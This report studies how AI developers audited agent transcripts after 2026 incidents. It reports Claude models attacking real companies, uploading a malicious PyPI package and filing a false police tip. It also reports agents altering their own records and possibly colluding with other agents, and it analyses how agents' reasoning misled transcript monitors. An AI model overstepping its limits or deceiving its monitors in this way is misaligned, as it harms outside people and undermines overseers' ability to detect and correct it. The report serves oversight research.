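Sweeps produced false alarms and missed cases. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. An early sweep for deception missed some agents that had altered parts of their own records, but a more specific sweep, added on the last visit, found them. When a classifier kept confusing two categories of messages, the team merged them in the published charts, which lost some detail but avoided reporting a distinction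 the classifier couldn't make.

Some of the machine-written work was easier to test. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with an estimate from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test could only use stretches where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

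No such answer key exists for judgements like whether an agent acted deceptively. A person has to read the passage, and the investigators found even short passages hard to understand without a lot of context. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the reader models' errors. They also say that without AI, an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

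### A reader that had taken part

The agents in 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the broader collection ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did nearly all the reading. An obvious objection is that agents running on this model had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, so the model might also cover for those agents when it reads about them.

Wijk and colleagues largely accept this. They say their method was not robust to deliberate deception by the reader models. They noticed no specific lies, but are not confident they would have. They also worry that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating could have made the model more inclined to side with the agents. They defend the method on practical grounds, saying the reader models let them understand the incident dramatically faster than they could have alone.

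The objection matters more for some findings than for others. The existence of the board, the number of messages and the general course of the attack don't depend on the reader model's honesty. The team counted the 70,000 messages on OpenAI's server by searching for fixed patterns in the text, and people read many of them. Hugging Face's own records match the transcripts on when the agents lost access. However, a dishonest reader model could have hidden some of the participants.

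Findings that something was rare or absent are much weaker. The sweeps found little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, as opposed to automatic checks. This could mean that the agents seldom thought about it, or that the AI readers failed to recognize such reasoning, described it too kindly or left it out on purpose. Wijk and colleagues warn that their scans can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

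Planted cases, like the fake guns in airport X-rays, would only partly distinguish these explanations. They would catch a careless reader more reliably than a dishonest one, because a dishonest model that recognized the planted passages could report them and still leave out real ones.

Using a reader model from another developer would guard better against a reader favouring agents that run on its own model, although the new reader might still see events from the agent's side. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. That model could have reread just a random tenth of the collection to show the investigators where the two readers disagreed.

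## Anthropic's repeated scans: from 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Over the next seven weeks it searched its records three times. The second search found an incident that the first had missed, and Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents.

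### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day, staff saw signs that Claude had got online and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had found three incidents. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise against a made-up company. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

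In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within an hour, and Claude used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's application.

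The earliest of these attacks dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three companies by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. By the sampling formula, a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of meeting one of the six. The PyPI attack, which worries Anthropic most, took place in a single run, so the chance of meeting that one was 0.7%. A 95% chance of meeting any of the six would have required about 55,000 runs. (The usual shortcut of 3 divided by the prevalence gives about 70,500, which is too high here because the sample would be a large part of the collection.)

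Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran. For most tests, it only checked a sample of transcripts automatically afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because these cases are so rare, a sample would probably miss all of them unless it included a large share of the runs.

The same kind of behaviour was much more common in a separate test by UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Ten random transcripts from that test would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so every agent had the opportunity to do harm. Reviewers can therefore save a lot of reading by starting with the runs where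 an agent could reach real systems. Anthropic couldn't do this before July because it didn't know that the exercises were connected to the internet.

### The transcripts that the July search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's upcoming investigation of the incidents, Anthropic's staff came across another set of runs with internet access, which the July search had missed. They scanned these runs and found a fourth incident, from January.

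An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the exit command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

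Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the miss. The company had many transcripts and wanted to disclose incidents quickly, so it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent decides where to look. The agent missed the whole set that included the January transcript, so the failure was one of coverage rather than of a reader wrongly judging that transcript harmless. Anthropic doesn't give the set's size or say why the agent overlooked it.

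A complete list of runs might have prevented this. The January run took place in the same partner's test environment as the other three incidents, and the agent got out by the same route as the research model. Once staff had found those three incidents, they could have listed every run started in that environment and checked that the search had read them all. A count of failed exit commands might also have drawn attention to the run, because the agent tried to quit eight times, which few agents do.

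The August discovery was partly luck, because staff found the gap in the first collection while collecting the records for another purpose. The outside investigators at OpenAI tested for such gaps deliberately, by tracing random messages back to the agents that had written them.

### A wider search in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched far more of its records.

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Result |
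|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Agentic search | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The set missed in July | Scan of that set | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Reported on 9 September | About 481 million | Search for signs of internet access, then reading by Claude | The same four incidents |

The first stage of the wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage and found no other case as severe as the four that Anthropic already knew about.

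Searching in two stages saves money because the first test is simple enough to run on everything, and Claude, which is more expensive to run, reads only the transcripts that test selects. That still left 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 380 years of full-time work to read at five minutes each. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of them, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts people read after the second stage.

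The two stages' catch rates multiply, as they do across layers of summaries. If the first stage catches 99% of the true cases and the second recognizes 90% of those it receives, the whole search finds about 89%. The first stage was probably stronger, because an agent can hardly attack a website without an address appearing in its transcript, though the stage could still miss a case if the transcript was incomplete. The second stage had to decide whether an agent with internet access had done something seriously wrong, which was harder.

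The search covered every transcript from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, along with training runs and sub-agent logs, but only "many" of the tests outside cybersecurity. It also looked for only one kind of problem. If an agent cheated entirely inside its test environment, the first stage would have dropped the transcript unless an address happened to appear in it. Anthropic reports only that it found nothing of similar or worse severity, which doesn't rule out milder incidents.

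### What four rediscoveries say about recall

Anthropic gives no figure for the search's recall. Its only published evidence of recall is that the search found all four known incidents again. This shows that the search worked at a basic level, since missing any of them would have revealed a serious fault.

But four cases is a very small sample. A search with 70% recall would find all four about 24% of the time, and one with 50% recall would find them about 6% of the time. Finding four out of four is statistically compatible with any recall above about 47%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise that limit to 65%, but four of those runs were near-copies of one another, so they hardly count as separate tests.

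The four incidents were also easier to find than a random selection would have been. Anthropic knew about them only because earlier searches had caught them, and whoever designed the new search knew what they looked like. The July search missed the January case because it never reached the transcript, so the miss doesn't make that case a harder test. The August scan found the incident once it had the right records. Finding it again shows that the wide search fixed the gap in coverage, but it is little evidence that Claude can recognize an attack that looks different.

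All four incidents also came from exercises by the same partner. An agent that misuses a real website during an office task might leave quite different signs.

Random sampling, which physicists at CMS use to check their filters, would be almost useless here. If ten serious cases remained among the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 122 million transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding even one.

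Planted cases would give much better information for the effort. Anthropic has suitable material from the simulated exercises it later built to measure how often its models repeat the behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which gives about 123 transcripts of serious misconduct that hurt nobody. Transcripts from other simulations, which covered software engineering and data work, would test whether the search also detects misconduct outside hacking exercises. Staff could mix a varied sample into the collection and count how many pass each stage. They would need to remove anything that marks the transcripts as simulations, or the reader might dismiss them.

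### Stated beliefs and altered transcripts

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

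By then, Anthropic had tested those statements. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of what the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, signs that they were real should have made it stop more often.

The researchers added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI attack. This raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

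When the researchers made a blunter change, adding a line that said the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. This result partly supports the July account, because a model that disregarded real harm would have had no reason to stop. Together, the two results suggest that Mythos 5 stopped only when there was no doubt that the systems were real, although it should have stopped as soon as they looked likely to be.

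A second test suggests that Mythos 5 was biased in interpreting the evidence. Researchers showed each result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The answer was yes for 79% of the results. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had asked it the question during the attack, and in 27% of cases its reasoning didn't address the matter. But in 72% it described the result as part of the simulation, so the cases it didn't address explain only a minority of the gap.

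The tests also undermined a hopeful conclusion about the research model. That model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. When researchers replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original transcript does not show that it usually would.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. After a business registration record was added, the model still acted against the company in about 67% of continuations, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read data.

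One limit of these experiments is that each continuation starts from a transcript in which the model has already gone a long way, so the model may partly be following its own example. Mythos 5 showed this effect clearly. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Another limit is that language models graded most of the results, and staff couldn't check them all.

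### When the reasoning misleads the reader

Reader models can make the same mistake Anthropic made in July. The company tested whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One, called auto mode, checks each action before Claude Code carries it out, and the other reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards |
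|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed: flagged about 1% of actions |
| Research model | 7% | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions in the attack |

Because of Mythos 5's reasoning, the second monitor treated everything as simulated and therefore allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

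This is good evidence for having a reader model judge what an agent did before it sees the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's outside investigators had a similar problem with a reader that adopted the agents' viewpoint. But removing the reasoning would have made the research model's attack harder to catch, since the monitor noticed it only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The safest approach is probably to read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person check any transcript flagged in either reading.

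It also raises a doubt about the wide search, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude saw the agents' reasoning when it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. If it did, an agent could have persuaded Claude not to raise an alarm, although Claude did recognize the PyPI attack.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, five days before the first review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test in which it had to invent a typical task for each of several randomly chosen webpages and carry it out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave none.

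The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

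Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) discloses this case and others on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four earlier incidents and says they did little harm.

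The search of 481 million transcripts covered many tests outside cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether it included the Philadelphia run. The run could have been searched and still gone unreported, because Anthropic reported only cases as severe as the first four. If it was searched, Claude either overlooked the tip or judged it too minor to report, and the second stage needs better instructions. If it wasn't, Anthropic needs a more complete list of its tests.

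The tip would have been hard to find by looking for signs of internet access, because the test was supposed to use real websites and every normal run would have shown those signs. A true summary such as "Submitted a contact form to complete the example task" could also obscure it. A rule that lists every form an agent submits to a real website would have caught it without any judgement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out submitting forms, so a scanner that checked only for broken instructions might have passed the run.

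### METR's verdict and Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It rates the risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An appendix to Anthropic's report describes how the company monitors its own use of Claude.

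In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

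If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that reason will weaken with each more capable model, and keeping the risk low will depend more on monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a November review of the report's section on automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's investigation of the four incidents is a separate project, with access to transcripts and staff and an initial term of eight weeks.

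Anthropic has changed its monitoring considerably since July. A new classifier monitors tests as they run. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the four incidents, but it built them after seeing those incidents. The company has also extended its later checks of transcripts to nearly all the work agents do internally. In October it switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches behaviour like the false tip.

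Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow similar rules. Before every test, they should check that the environment is sealed, make sure the exercise can be solved, and tell the agent which systems it may attack. The instructions should read "do not access the internet" instead of "you have no internet access", because the second can turn out to be false.

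A working way to quit without penalty might have prevented two of the incidents. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times. When researchers gave the research model this option, it abandoned the exercise every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

More alarms will help only if people take them seriously. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automatic checks flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for faults such as rewarding cheating. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed such flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. The company was producing new environments faster than its staff could check them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.
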